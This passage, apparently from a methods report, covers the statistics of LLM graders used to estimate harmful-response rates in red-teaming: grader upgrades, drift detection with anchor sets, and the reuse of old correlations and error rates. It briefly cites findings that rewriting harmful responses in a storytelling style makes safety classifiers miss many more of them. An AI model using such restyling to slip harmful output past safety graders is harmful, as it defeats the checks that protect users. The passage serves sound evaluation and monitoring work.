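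The table gives the change in average score and the separation between clean and flawed anchors, measured in standard deviations (SD) within each group. A separation of d implies a correlation of d/√(d² + 4) in a set that is half clean and half flawed.

| Upgrade | Change in average anchor score | Separation, old → new | Implied correlation, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.68 → 0.85 |
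| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.45 → 0.89 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.34 → 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | 0.45 SD stricter | 3.52 → 3.11 | 0.87 → 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 flash → pro | 0.42 SD more lenient | 1.78 → 2.12 | 0.66 → 0.73 |

Newer graders were not consistently stricter, but three of the five were better than their predecessors at telling clean anchors from flawed ones. The correlations implied by these results are higher than ordinary proposals would give, because clean and flawed anchors are easier to tell apart.

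### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang model a grader's score as g(w·z + b), where z is the grader's assessment of an item on several criteria, w is the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g is the function that turns the total into a score. An upgrade can change any of these, with different effects on the correlation ρ.

A change in b, called an *origin* shift, moves all items in the same direction and keeps their order. Qwen's upgrade mainly caused this kind of shift, by about 0.3 SD on both the anchors and the other proposals. When scores are numerical, an origin shift is a constant bias, so it changes neither the correlation nor the best weight.

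With a yes-or-no grader, an origin shift moves the threshold for flagging a response. Suppose the running example's grader has underlying scores that follow bell curves with the same spread for harmful and harmless responses. A shift of 0.3 SD toward leniency would lower its true positive rate from 80% to 71% and its false positive rate from 5% to 2.6%. The flagged rate would drop from 12.5% to 9.4%, but the correlation would rise slightly, from 0.68 to 0.70. A shift of the same size toward strictness would lower the correlation to 0.63.

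A change in w is an *order* shift, in which some pairs of items swap places. Gemma's new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. No conversion of the old scores can reproduce such a change. If the old and new scores have a correlation of r with each other, the new correlation with human ratings can be anywhere in the range

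ρr ± √((1 − ρ²)(1 − r²)).

For ρ = 0.68 and r = 0.8, this range runs from 0.10 to 0.98. Comparing the new grader with the old one therefore indicates very little about how many human ratings the new one will save. In Gemma's case, the reordering was an improvement. The new version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five open-weight graders, including its predecessor. If the Pearson correlations were similar, the upgrade roughly tripled the possible saving.

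In a *resolution* failure, g starts giving different items the same score. Mistral's new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set, although its written comments still differed between proposals. If every score is the same, the correlation is undefined and the grader can't improve the estimate.

Scores concentrated on one value can still be useful, especially when harm is rare. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful and a grader gives 93% of responses the same low score. If the remaining 7% are all harmful, the scores have a correlation of 0.82 with harm. Even the collapsed Mistral version had a rank correlation of at least 0.29 with the reviewers, about the same as most of the others, although it did badly on the anchors. The collapse had a larger effect on choosing the best proposals, as 59% of the top 30% changed.

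### Rerunning the new grader on old items

A new grader usually requires no new human ratings. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the evaluator can run the new grader on the responses people have already rated. In the running example, that takes 291 calls and costs about 0.3 units. The evaluator then calculates the new correlation, refits the weight, and runs the new grader on the rest of the sample.

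Mixing grader versions biases the estimate. If the evaluator keeps the old grader's scores for the paired items but uses the more lenient version for the large sample, the expected flagged rate is 12.5% in the paired items and 9.4% in the large sample, so the correction no longer averages zero. With a weight of 0.62, the estimate averages 8.1% instead of 10%.

### Same grader, different harmful-response rate

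A new version of the tested model may produce harmful responses more or less often than the old one, which changes the correlation even if the grader is as accurate as before. The table shows how much the correlation changes when sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 95%.

| Harmful-response rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are harmful | Correlation | Best weight | Variance ratio |
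|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27.5% | 87% | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 64% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 3% | 7.25% | 33% | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

With fresh human ratings of the new model, using an outdated correlation only makes the estimate less precise.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the flagged rate by multiplying it by the share of flags that people confirm as harmful. Because that share is lower for the new model, it has to come from the model under test. Applying the old model's 64% share to the new model's 5.75% flagged rate gives an estimate of 3.7% when the true rate is 1%.

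### Correcting new scores with old human ratings

The most serious error is to treat old paired items as if they came from the new model. Suppose the harmful-response rate falls from 10% to 1%. The grader overstated the old model's rate by 2.5 percentage points, so PPI with a weight of 1 subtracts 2.5 points from the new model's flagged rate of 5.75% and gives an estimate of 3.25%.

A weight fitted to the old model gives a larger error. The estimate is

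Ȳ_old + λ (F̄_new − F̄_old),

where the first and last averages come from the old paired items. With unchanged error rates, a change in the true rate moves the flagged rate by J times as much, where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.75. The estimate therefore captures a share λJ of the true change. At the old model's best weight, λJ equals ρ², so the estimate moves only 46% of the way from the old rate to the new one.

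| Weight | Share of the change captured | Estimate when the true rate falls to 1% | Estimate when the true rate rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old human ratings alone) | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.62 (best for the old model) | 46% | 5.8% | 19.3% |
| 1 (PPI) | 75% | 3.25% | 25% |
| 1.33 (1/J) | 100% | 1% | 30% |

The last column is the more dangerous case, because the estimate misses much of a safety regression. The reported precision doesn't reveal the error either. With 291 old ratings and a weight of 0.62, the 95% interval after the fall to 1% would run from about 3.3% to 8.4%, which excludes the true rate. Pooling 50 new paired items with the 291 old ones only reduces PPI's bias from 2.25 points to 1.9.

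Correcting by sensitivity and specificity avoids this bias if both are unchanged. The method, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening. It solves the equation for the flagged rate:

estimated rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the new model, this gives (0.0575 + 0.95 − 1)/0.75 = 0.01, the correct rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared this estimator with PPI and others in a simulation where the human-labelled set and the test set had different true rates. Only this estimator stayed unbiased. Fiedler shows algebraically that using a weight of 1/J with old paired items gives exactly the same estimate, as in the last row of the table.

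The estimate is unbiased but imprecise. With 291 old ratings, its standard error is about 1.8 percentage points after the rate falls to 1%, mostly because the false positive rate is uncertain. About 30 new human ratings of the new model would give the same precision without any assumption about the grader.

Small changes in specificity also cause large errors when harm is rare. Fiedler derives the bias from using another model's error rates, which is

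[θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J,

where θ is the new model's true rate and J comes from the old model. If specificity drops from 95% to 93% and the true rate is 1%, the estimate averages 3.6%. If specificity rises to 97%, the estimate averages −1.6%, which is impossible. A 10-point drop in sensitivity would shift the estimate by only 0.13 points.

### How much do error rates vary between tested models?

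Fiedler measured error rates for two tested models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with known answers. The graders received each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Sensitivity here is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects.

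| Subject | Grader | Sensitivity, Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | Specificity, Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 89% / 95% | 51% / 57% |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 88% / 92% | 76% / 75% |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 75% / 99% | 35% / 40% |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 75% / 98% | 44% / 55% |
| Law | Mistral Large | 86% / 84% | 28% / 34% |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 77% / 85% | 62% / 64% |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 71% / 65% | 64% / 80% |
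| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 48% / 51% | 89% / 92% |

The graders' sensitivity differed between the tested models by 2 to 24 points, and their specificity by 1 to 16. Some of this is sampling error, and only four of the 16 differences have 95% intervals that exclude zero. In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and 22 points behind with the other. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

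Error rates that look similar for two models may still be unsafe to share between them. In math, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both graders, and the two models were almost equally accurate. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind with one grader and 6 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats J and its change between models as warning signs, but doesn't take a good result on them as a guarantee that sharing is safe.

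These graders were much worse at rejecting wrong answers than a good safety grader is at passing harmless responses, so the numbers don't transfer directly to red-teaming. But safety graders have a similar weakness. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that they missed more harmful responses after a language model rewrote the responses in a storytelling style, though restyling had almost no effect on human judgements. The share missed rose by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. If a new model's style caused the same 24-point rise for the running example's grader, sensitivity would fall from 80% to 56%. With the harmful-response rate still at 10%, correcting with the old error rates would give an estimate of 6.8%.

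The attack can change the error rates too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that attacks which generate many responses and keep the one a grader scores as most harmful tend to collect the grader's false positives. Suppose an attack makes up to 10 attempts per prompt and stops when the grader flags a response. If all the responses are harmless and the grader's errors are independent, a false positive rate of 5% per response becomes 40% per prompt. The attack makes more attempts against a more resistant model, so that model can look less safe than it is.

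### Detecting a changed grader

Anchors, which are responses with human ratings, can reveal a change in the grader because the responses and ratings stay fixed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses them to continuously monitor a grader that its provider may update without notice. At regular intervals, the current grader rescores a randomly chosen anchor, and a sequential test tracks the average gap between the grader's scores and the human ratings.

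The test works like a series of bets. The analyst starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and, before each anchor score, bets some of it that the average gap has moved in a given direction. If the grader has not changed, the bets are fair, and by a theorem of Jean Ville the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. With one test for each direction and an alarm at 20 units, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. An ordinary significance test repeated after every observation has no such limit. In Li's simulations, a rolling test at the 5% level gave false alarms in 75% of the streams with no change.

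A second test checks for a drop in the quality of the system being evaluated. If it raises an alarm, the method waits for a set number of items, called the guard window, to see whether the test on the anchors raises one too. If it does, the method attributes the change to the grader, and otherwise to the system. This rule works because a stricter grader can make the system look worse, but a change in the system can't affect the anchors' scores.

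Li tested this on scores for assistant responses and summaries, with 60 simulated streams per condition. The test used a real change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Anchors | How often one is rescored | Detected, assistant responses | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 62% | 38% |
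| 200 | Every 5 items | 100% | 83% |

At the highest setting, the median delay for assistant responses was 498 items, or about 100 anchor scores. Li also tried a stricter grading prompt, which lowered scores enough to trigger the system alarm. With a guard window of 300 items, the method attributed the alarm to the grader in 110 of 120 streams of assistant responses and in all the streams of summaries.

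Li's test tracks only the average gap, so it can miss an order shift. For example, a new grader might catch 60% of harmful responses instead of 80% and flag 7.2% of harmless ones instead of 5%. If 10% of the anchor responses are harmful, the flagged rate stays at 12.5% and the test raises no alarm, even though the correlation has fallen from 0.68 to 0.48. Separate tests on harmful and harmless anchors would reveal the change, but there would then be four tests instead of two, so the alarm threshold would have to rise from 20 to 40.

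### An audit before switching graders

Developers who choose when to upgrade the grader can test the new version first. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grader calls on stratified anchors, with three checks in a fixed order.

1. Has resolution collapsed? If more than half of the scores have the same value, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart, don't use the new grader.
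2. Has the order changed? If the old and new versions agree on rankings less well than each version agrees with itself on a second run, rescore everything or keep the old version.
3. Has only the origin moved? If the versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions, recalibrate the scores on the anchors.

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing results from the three open-weight upgrades, so the two commercial pairs were the first independent tests. The audit recommended recalibration for both. However, anchors can detect a change without measuring its size accurately. When Zhang and Yang rescored 220 other proposals with the GPT pair, the versions disagreed on 33% of decisions, compared with 12.5% on the anchors, and the shift was 0.73 SD instead of 0.45 SD. Recalibration reduced the disagreement to 19%. For Gemma, the shift was larger on the anchors (0.30 SD)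 than on other proposals (0.11 SD).

The audit needs some changes for red-teaming. Its rule against graders that give half their scores the same value would exclude the running example's grader, since 87.5% of its verdicts are "not harmful". The evaluator should check sensitivity and specificity instead. A combined estimate also doesn't need recalibration, because refitting the weight on the rescored paired items serves the same purpose.

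The choice of anchors matters more when harm is rare. A random set of 48 responses would contain about five harmful ones if the harm rate were 10%, and probably none if it were 1%. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors were enough for graders that had not collapsed, provided the set deliberately included both clean and flawed items. But with only 24 harmless responses, the estimate of a 5% false positive rate would have a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would require 475 human-rated harmless responses.

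### What anchors cannot reveal

Anchors can't show how well the grader scores a new model's responses, because the new model didn't write any of the anchors. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge drift" for this problem, in which a fixed grader agrees less with people because the cases it scores have changed. Li uses the same term for a change in the grader itself. An anchor test can detect only a change in the grader, so a finding of "no judge drift" on anchors doesn't show whether the grader still agrees with people on the new model's responses.

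In the running example, a large change in the grader's error rates could go unnoticed. Suppose the flagged rate falls from 12.5% to 5.75% after a model update, while the anchor scores stay the same. The new model may have a harmful-response rate of 1%, with the grader as accurate as before. Or its rate may still be 10%, with a new style of response that lowers the grader's sensitivity to 50% and its false positive rate to 0.8%. Both cases produce the same flagged rate, so correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimate of 1% in both.

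A fairly small number of new human ratings can distinguish these cases. Among 50 randomly chosen responses from the new model, the chance of finding at most one harmful response is 91% if the true rate is 1%, but 3% if it is 10%.

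## Does a shrunk correlation keep its gains after a version change?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would measure the correlation on one version of a grader or tested model, shrink the correlation from a small pilot on the next version toward it, and compare the resulting estimates with those from the new pilot alone. Published methods for reusing old evaluations carry over information other than this correlation, so the variance ratios below are calculated rather than measured in an experiment.

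### What existing methods carry over

The closest work is *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reuses earlier evaluation rounds in which experts checked a random subset of the labels from crowdworkers, vendors or automated judges. The new round has no expert labels. *HERO* first estimates each rater's sensitivity and specificity from the old rounds and finds the rate that best explains the new round's labels. It then applies a control variate, which compares the average of some feature of the new items, such as a label predicted by GPT-5, with its average in the much larger historical set.

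In a test on defects in generated 3D assets, the true defect rate was 24%. A majority vote among the raters gave 11% on average, and the two-step method gave 28.8%. The control variate lowered the standard deviation from 7.0 to 6.4 points. Across this test and a second one on safety, the reduction was about 5% to 10%, or 10% to 19% less variance. However, Ruan and colleagues refit the control variate's weight in each round and took only the raters' error rates and the feature's average from past data, so the experiment does not show whether an old weight or correlation would still work.

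Emmenegger and colleagues also set the weight separately for each task, or fix it at 1. One version of their method mixes a conversion curve learned from other tasks with one fitted to the task itself, using the mix that correlates best with that task's human ratings. This protects against a task that differs from the rest, but the method needs more labels to become stable. Their data came from answers collected daily over about four months. They note that an evaluator could borrow information across time in the same way, but they analysed only one day.

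Other methods are less directly relevant. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses earlier models' right and wrong answers to make testing a new model more efficient. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that such records can bias a new model's results toward outdated patterns. In numerical integration, *Vector-Valued Control Variates* (2021) and *Meta-learning Control Variates* (2023) share information among related problems, though the first does not settle when the extra accuracy justifies the extra computation. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a low-fidelity source that improves with use. Its method needs a known limit on the gap between that source and the target. It also assumes that the target stays fixed, and a new version of the tested model would violate that assumption.

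### The cost of an outdated correlation

Suppose that the evaluator has fresh human ratings of the new version, so the estimate stays centred on them whatever the weight. Grading is free, both sets of scores are Gaussian with a known variance of 1, and the pilot is separate and costs nothing. Stanley and colleagues use a similar Gaussian setting. The best weight then equals the new correlation ρ. For any other weight λ, the variance ratio is

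1 + λ² − 2λρ = 1 − ρ² + (λ − ρ)².

As in the earlier shrinkage formula, the evaluator gives a share k to the weight from the new pilot and 1 − k to the old value, here the old correlation. With known variances, the pilot weight is simply the pilot's covariance, which has variance V = (1 + ρ²)/(m − 1). If B is the gap between the old correlation and the new one, the average variance ratio is

1 − ρ² + k²V + (1 − k)²B².

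The term k²V comes from pilot noise, and (1 − k)²B² comes from the outdated prior. As k increases, the first term grows at a rate of 2kV and the second shrinks at a rate of 2(1 − k)B². The two rates are equal at the best share given earlier, k = B²/(B² + V). Their sum is then VB²/(V + B²), which is smaller than either V or B².

The table assumes an old correlation of 0.68.

| True correlation now | Pilot items | Pilot only | Half and half | Old correlation only | Best mix (pilot's share) |
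|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 (0%) |
| 0.30 | 10 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.98 (54%) |
| 0 | 10 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.46 | 1.09 (81%) |
| 0.68 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 (0%) |
| 0.30 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.93 (87%) |
| 0 | 50 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.46 | 1.02 (96%) |

Shrinkage keeps nearly all of its gain if the correlation is unchanged after the version change. If the correlation has fallen to 0.30, little gain is possible, because even the exact weight would give a ratio of 0.91. Most of the loss then comes from the grader's lower correlation, and a better prior could not recover it.

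With 10 pilot items, averaging the old correlation equally with the pilot estimate beats using the pilot alone whenever the new correlation is above about 0.10, but with 50 items the new correlation has to be above 0.41. The larger pilot has less noise for the old correlation to reduce, so the error from an outdated value more easily outweighs the benefit.

The evaluator can also choose by judging how likely the correlation is to drop. Suppose it either stays at 0.68 or drops to zero. Half and half then gives the lower variance on average unless the chance of a drop exceeds 79% with a pilot of 10, or 18% with a pilot of 50. Few evaluators would put the chance as high as 79%, but 18% is more plausible after a major change to the tested model.

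As in the earlier shrinkage table, these figures make the small pilot look somewhat worse than necessary. At a correlation of 0.68, using the pilot's own standard deviations instead of the known ones lowers the ratio for a pilot of 10 alone from 0.70 to about 0.58. Mixing in the old correlation then improves it only to about 0.55.

An old correlation helps more when ratings are yes-or-no. With the running example's error rates and a pilot of 10, the covariance is so noisy that the pilot alone gives a ratio of about 1.02, while half and half gives 0.66 if nothing has changed. The old correlation is therefore most valuable when harmful responses are few and the new pilot is tiny.

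The old correlation helps much less when an evaluator buys the full 300 human ratings. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, fitting the weight to 300 ratings adds only about 0.005 to the variance ratio, so even a perfect prior could lower the ratio by no more than that. The old correlation still matters for deciding how many ratings to buy. An evaluator who plans for a variance ratio of 0.54 and gets 0.98 needs about 80% more human ratings than planned.

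### Carry over the correlation, not the raw weight

In practice, the variances are not 1, so the weight is ρσ_Y/σ_F, and a new version can change both standard deviations as well as the correlation. Suppose the harmful-response rate falls from 10% to 1% and the grader's error rates stay the same. The best weight then falls from 0.62 to 0.14, so the old weight is 4.5 times the best weight for the new version.

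That factor is the product of two equal factors. For a yes-or-no grader with fixed error rates, the correlation equals J × σ_Y/σ_F, where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The ratio of standard deviations falls by a factor of 2.12, so the correlation does too, and the weight, which is their product, falls by a factor of 2.12². An evaluator who carries over the correlation but recalculates the standard deviations removes one of the two errors. Carrying over the error rates instead removes both, because the weight equals J × σ_Y²/σ_F².

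| Carried over from the old version | Weight, rate falls from 10% to 1% | Variance ratio | Weight, rate rises from 1% to 10% | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 0.62 | 2.16 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Correlation, with both standard deviations new | 0.29 | 1.03 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Correlation and σ_Y, with only σ_F new | 0.88 | 3.89 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Error rates, with both standard deviations new | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

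When the rate falls, using the raw weight gives more than twice the variance of human ratings alone. Using the old correlation loses the gain but raises the variance by only 3%. The third row shows an easy mistake to make. Because the grader has scored everything, the evaluator knows the new σ_F at once and may update it while keeping the old σ_Y, which is worse than updating neither.

The last row is the best because the example holds the error rates fixed, an assumption Ruan and colleagues also make about their raters. With fresh human ratings, an error in J only reduces precision. If the true J were 0.60 instead of 0.75, the weight would be 25% too large but would still achieve 94% of the possible saving.

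The new σ_Y has to come from human ratings, and it depends on the harmful-response rate the evaluation is trying to measure. At a true rate of 1%, 300 ratings contain three harmful responses on average. If a separate batch of 300 contained six, the estimated rate would be 2%, σ_Y would be about 40% too high, and the old correlation would give a ratio of 1.30. If the batch contained one, the ratio would be 0.90, because the low σ_Y would partly offset the outdated correlation. Estimating σ_Y from the main ratings instead would bring back the small bias of a fitted weight, unless the evaluator uses cross-fitting.

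Rates in this range are realistic. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), the Gemma family had the highest average harmful-response rate of the families tested, at 5.55%. σ_Y can also change with the raters. In the same study, two people labelled the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103. Those counts give standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.30, so a new rater could shift the weight by a fifth with no change in the grader or the tested model.

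### Safeguards against an outdated prior

**Widening the prior.** The evaluator can add variance to the prior for each version since the last measurement. The earlier prior had a standard deviation of 0.3 on Fisher's scale, which allowed for a typical change of 0.27 over one version. The standard deviation would rise to 0.40 after two versions and 0.49 after three, and the prior, which was worth 14 Gaussian pilot items, would then be worth 9 and 7. An evaluator who measures the correlation for every version only has to allow for one version's change.

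The size of the typical change is hard to estimate. Fiedler's error rates for two tested models give a rough idea. If half of the responses were correct, the implied correlations would differ between the models by a typical 0.24 on Fisher's scale, and by as much as 0.47 for one grader in biology. Part of that difference is sampling error, and the two models came from different developers. For the five grader upgrades in Zhang and Yang's study, the typical change was 0.48, but only 0.25 without Gemma, so a single upgrade can nearly double the estimate.

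After a grader upgrade, evaluators can run the new grader on the responses that humans have already rated and compute its correlation for every earlier tested model, so they don't need to make such a guess. The prior is out of date only when the tested model changes.

If the evaluation covers many harm categories, the evaluator can estimate the typical change from the new data, because the average squared gap between the pilot weights and the old ones is about B² + V. If that average is 0.30 and the pilot noise V is 0.12, then B² is about 0.18, and the best share for the pilot is 0.18/0.30, or 60%. Li and Ignatiadis use the same idea to shrink the estimates themselves, using the gaps across many categories to set the amount of shrinkage.

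The earlier two-standard-deviation check on the prior often misses a drop in the grader's correlation after a version change. With the same prior of 0.68 and a Gaussian pilot, it would detect a useless grader only 36% of the time with 10 items and 87% of the time with 50. It would detect a fall to 0.30 only 12% of the time with 10 items and 16% with 50. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the old correlation still holds.

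*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a different check, which uses the old calibration to convert grader scores into expected ratings, then tests whether these differ on average from each new model's actual ratings. If they do, the evaluator should recalibrate or refuse to report an absolute level. When the rate falls from 10% to 1% in the running example, the old calibration predicts 5.8%. With 50 new ratings, that gap would be about 2.3 standard errors, and the test would detect it about two times in three. But like the anchor test, this check measures only the average gap, so it cannot replace a measurement of the correlation.

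*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) restates the result that a control variate reduces variance only if its weight lies between zero and twice the best weight. An evaluator who doesn't know the best weight but is confident that the new correlation is at least 0.2 can safely use any weight up to 0.4 in standardised units. Using half the old correlation as the weight also reduces variance, as long as the new correlation is more than a quarter of the old one.

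Using only the human ratings guarantees a ratio of 1. A compromise is to ignore the grader only when the pilot covariance is negative. This happens in half of all pilots if the grader's scores are uncorrelated with the human ratings, but in only about 1% if the correlation is still 0.68. The table compares these rules, using a Gaussian pilot of 10 for those that need a pilot.

| Rule | Correlation still 0.68 | Now 0.30 | Now 0 |
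|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and old correlation, half and half | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| Old correlation capped at 0.4, no pilot | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Half the old correlation, no pilot | 0.65 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Half the old correlation, or human ratings alone if the pilot covariance is negative | 0.66 | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| Human ratings alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the old correlation is crude but works surprisingly well. It loses some precision if nothing has changed, but in the other two cases it matches or beats half and half without a pilot. Using a pilot only to decide whether to trust the grader then halves the remaining loss from a useless grader. All the rules depend on the old correlation having been accurate, and calculating the standardised weights still requires the new σ_Y and σ_F.

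### Sharing pilots across related designs

These rules use one old correlation. With several earlier versions, the evaluator could look for a pattern in how the correlation changes. In their October 2026 paper on active pilot sampling, Coons and colleagues do something similar in engineering. An engineer looking for the best place for a sensor, for example, has to estimate an average at many candidate designs, and the correlation between the accurate model and the faster, less accurate one differs between designs. Running a fresh pilot at every design takes a lot of computation and gives noisy estimates, while using a single average covariance matrix ignores the differences. Their covariance emulator predicts the matrix at a new design from pilots at other designs.

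The emulator first splits each pilot's covariance matrix into standard deviations and correlations. It then takes the logarithm of each standard deviation and the matrix logarithm of the correlation matrix. The resulting numbers can take any value, so predictions always convert back into a valid covariance matrix. With one grader and one human rating, the matrix logarithm gives exactly Fisher's z. The emulator fits a separate smooth curve to each number with a Gaussian process, whose predictions depend more on nearby designs and become more uncertain far from the data. The emulator also allows for the noise in each pilot, which it simulates assuming that the model outputs are Gaussian.

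The emulator also helps choose where to run the next pilot. At first it picks the design where its predictions are most uncertain, and later it favours designs that also look promising for the final goal.

Coons and colleagues compared it with simpler approaches on a benchmark with one accurate model and two faster, less accurate ones. All the methods used 12 pilot designs and had the same total budget, including the pilots. Regret is how far the chosen design falls short of the best one, and the table shows how many times smaller it was than with the accurate model alone.

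| Source of the covariance matrix | After 20% of the budget | After 50% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | 2.6 | 13.6 | 35.8 |
| One average matrix for all designs | 2.2 | 8.3 | 16.4 |
| Fresh pilot at every design | 0.7 | 3.4 | 10.0 |

Early on, fresh pilots did worse than using no low-fidelity model, because each pilot was too noisy. With only six pilot designs, the average matrix beat the emulator 2.1 to 1.8 at the 20% mark, but the emulator was well ahead by the end. In a sensor-placement test, the average matrix cut the estimator's variance to 50% of that from the accurate model alone, and adapting the weights to each location lowered it only to 48%. Most of the gain in precision therefore came from having any reasonable covariance matrix. An evaluator with a short history might similarly do well enough with the average correlation over earlier versions.

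Applying the emulator to model versions would require a scale on which neighbouring versions have similar correlations. Unlike a sensor's position, a version number doesn't provide such a scale. The flagged rate could be used instead, because the evaluator knows it without any human ratings and the correlation varies smoothly with it when the grader's error rates are constant. But two models with the same flagged rate can have different correlations if one model's style causes the grader to misjudge its outputs.

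The new version would also usually lie at the edge of the data. Coons and colleagues can run pilots on both sides of a design, whereas an evaluator who orders versions by release date always has to extrapolate. Suppose correlations vary between versions with a standard deviation of 0.3 on Fisher's scale, neighbouring versions have a correlation of 0.8, and the evaluator has measured one version with an error of 0.13. With the type of smooth curve that the emulator uses, the prediction's standard deviation is 0.20 for the next version and 0.28 for the one after, which is barely better than the 0.3 without any measurement. A sudden change, like the one from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 as a grader, would break the smoothness assumption.

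The method also needs pilot data from many past versions, which few evaluators have. The benchmark used 8 or 14 pilot designs in total, including two initial ones, and most had 16 or 32 samples each. Thirty-two Gaussian samples carry about as much information about the correlation as 150 yes-or-no pairs at the running example's rates. The evaluator would therefore need roughly 150 human ratings for each of eight or more versions, all collected under the same instructions. The evaluator would also have to replace the Gaussian noise model with one that can handle pilots containing no harmful responses.
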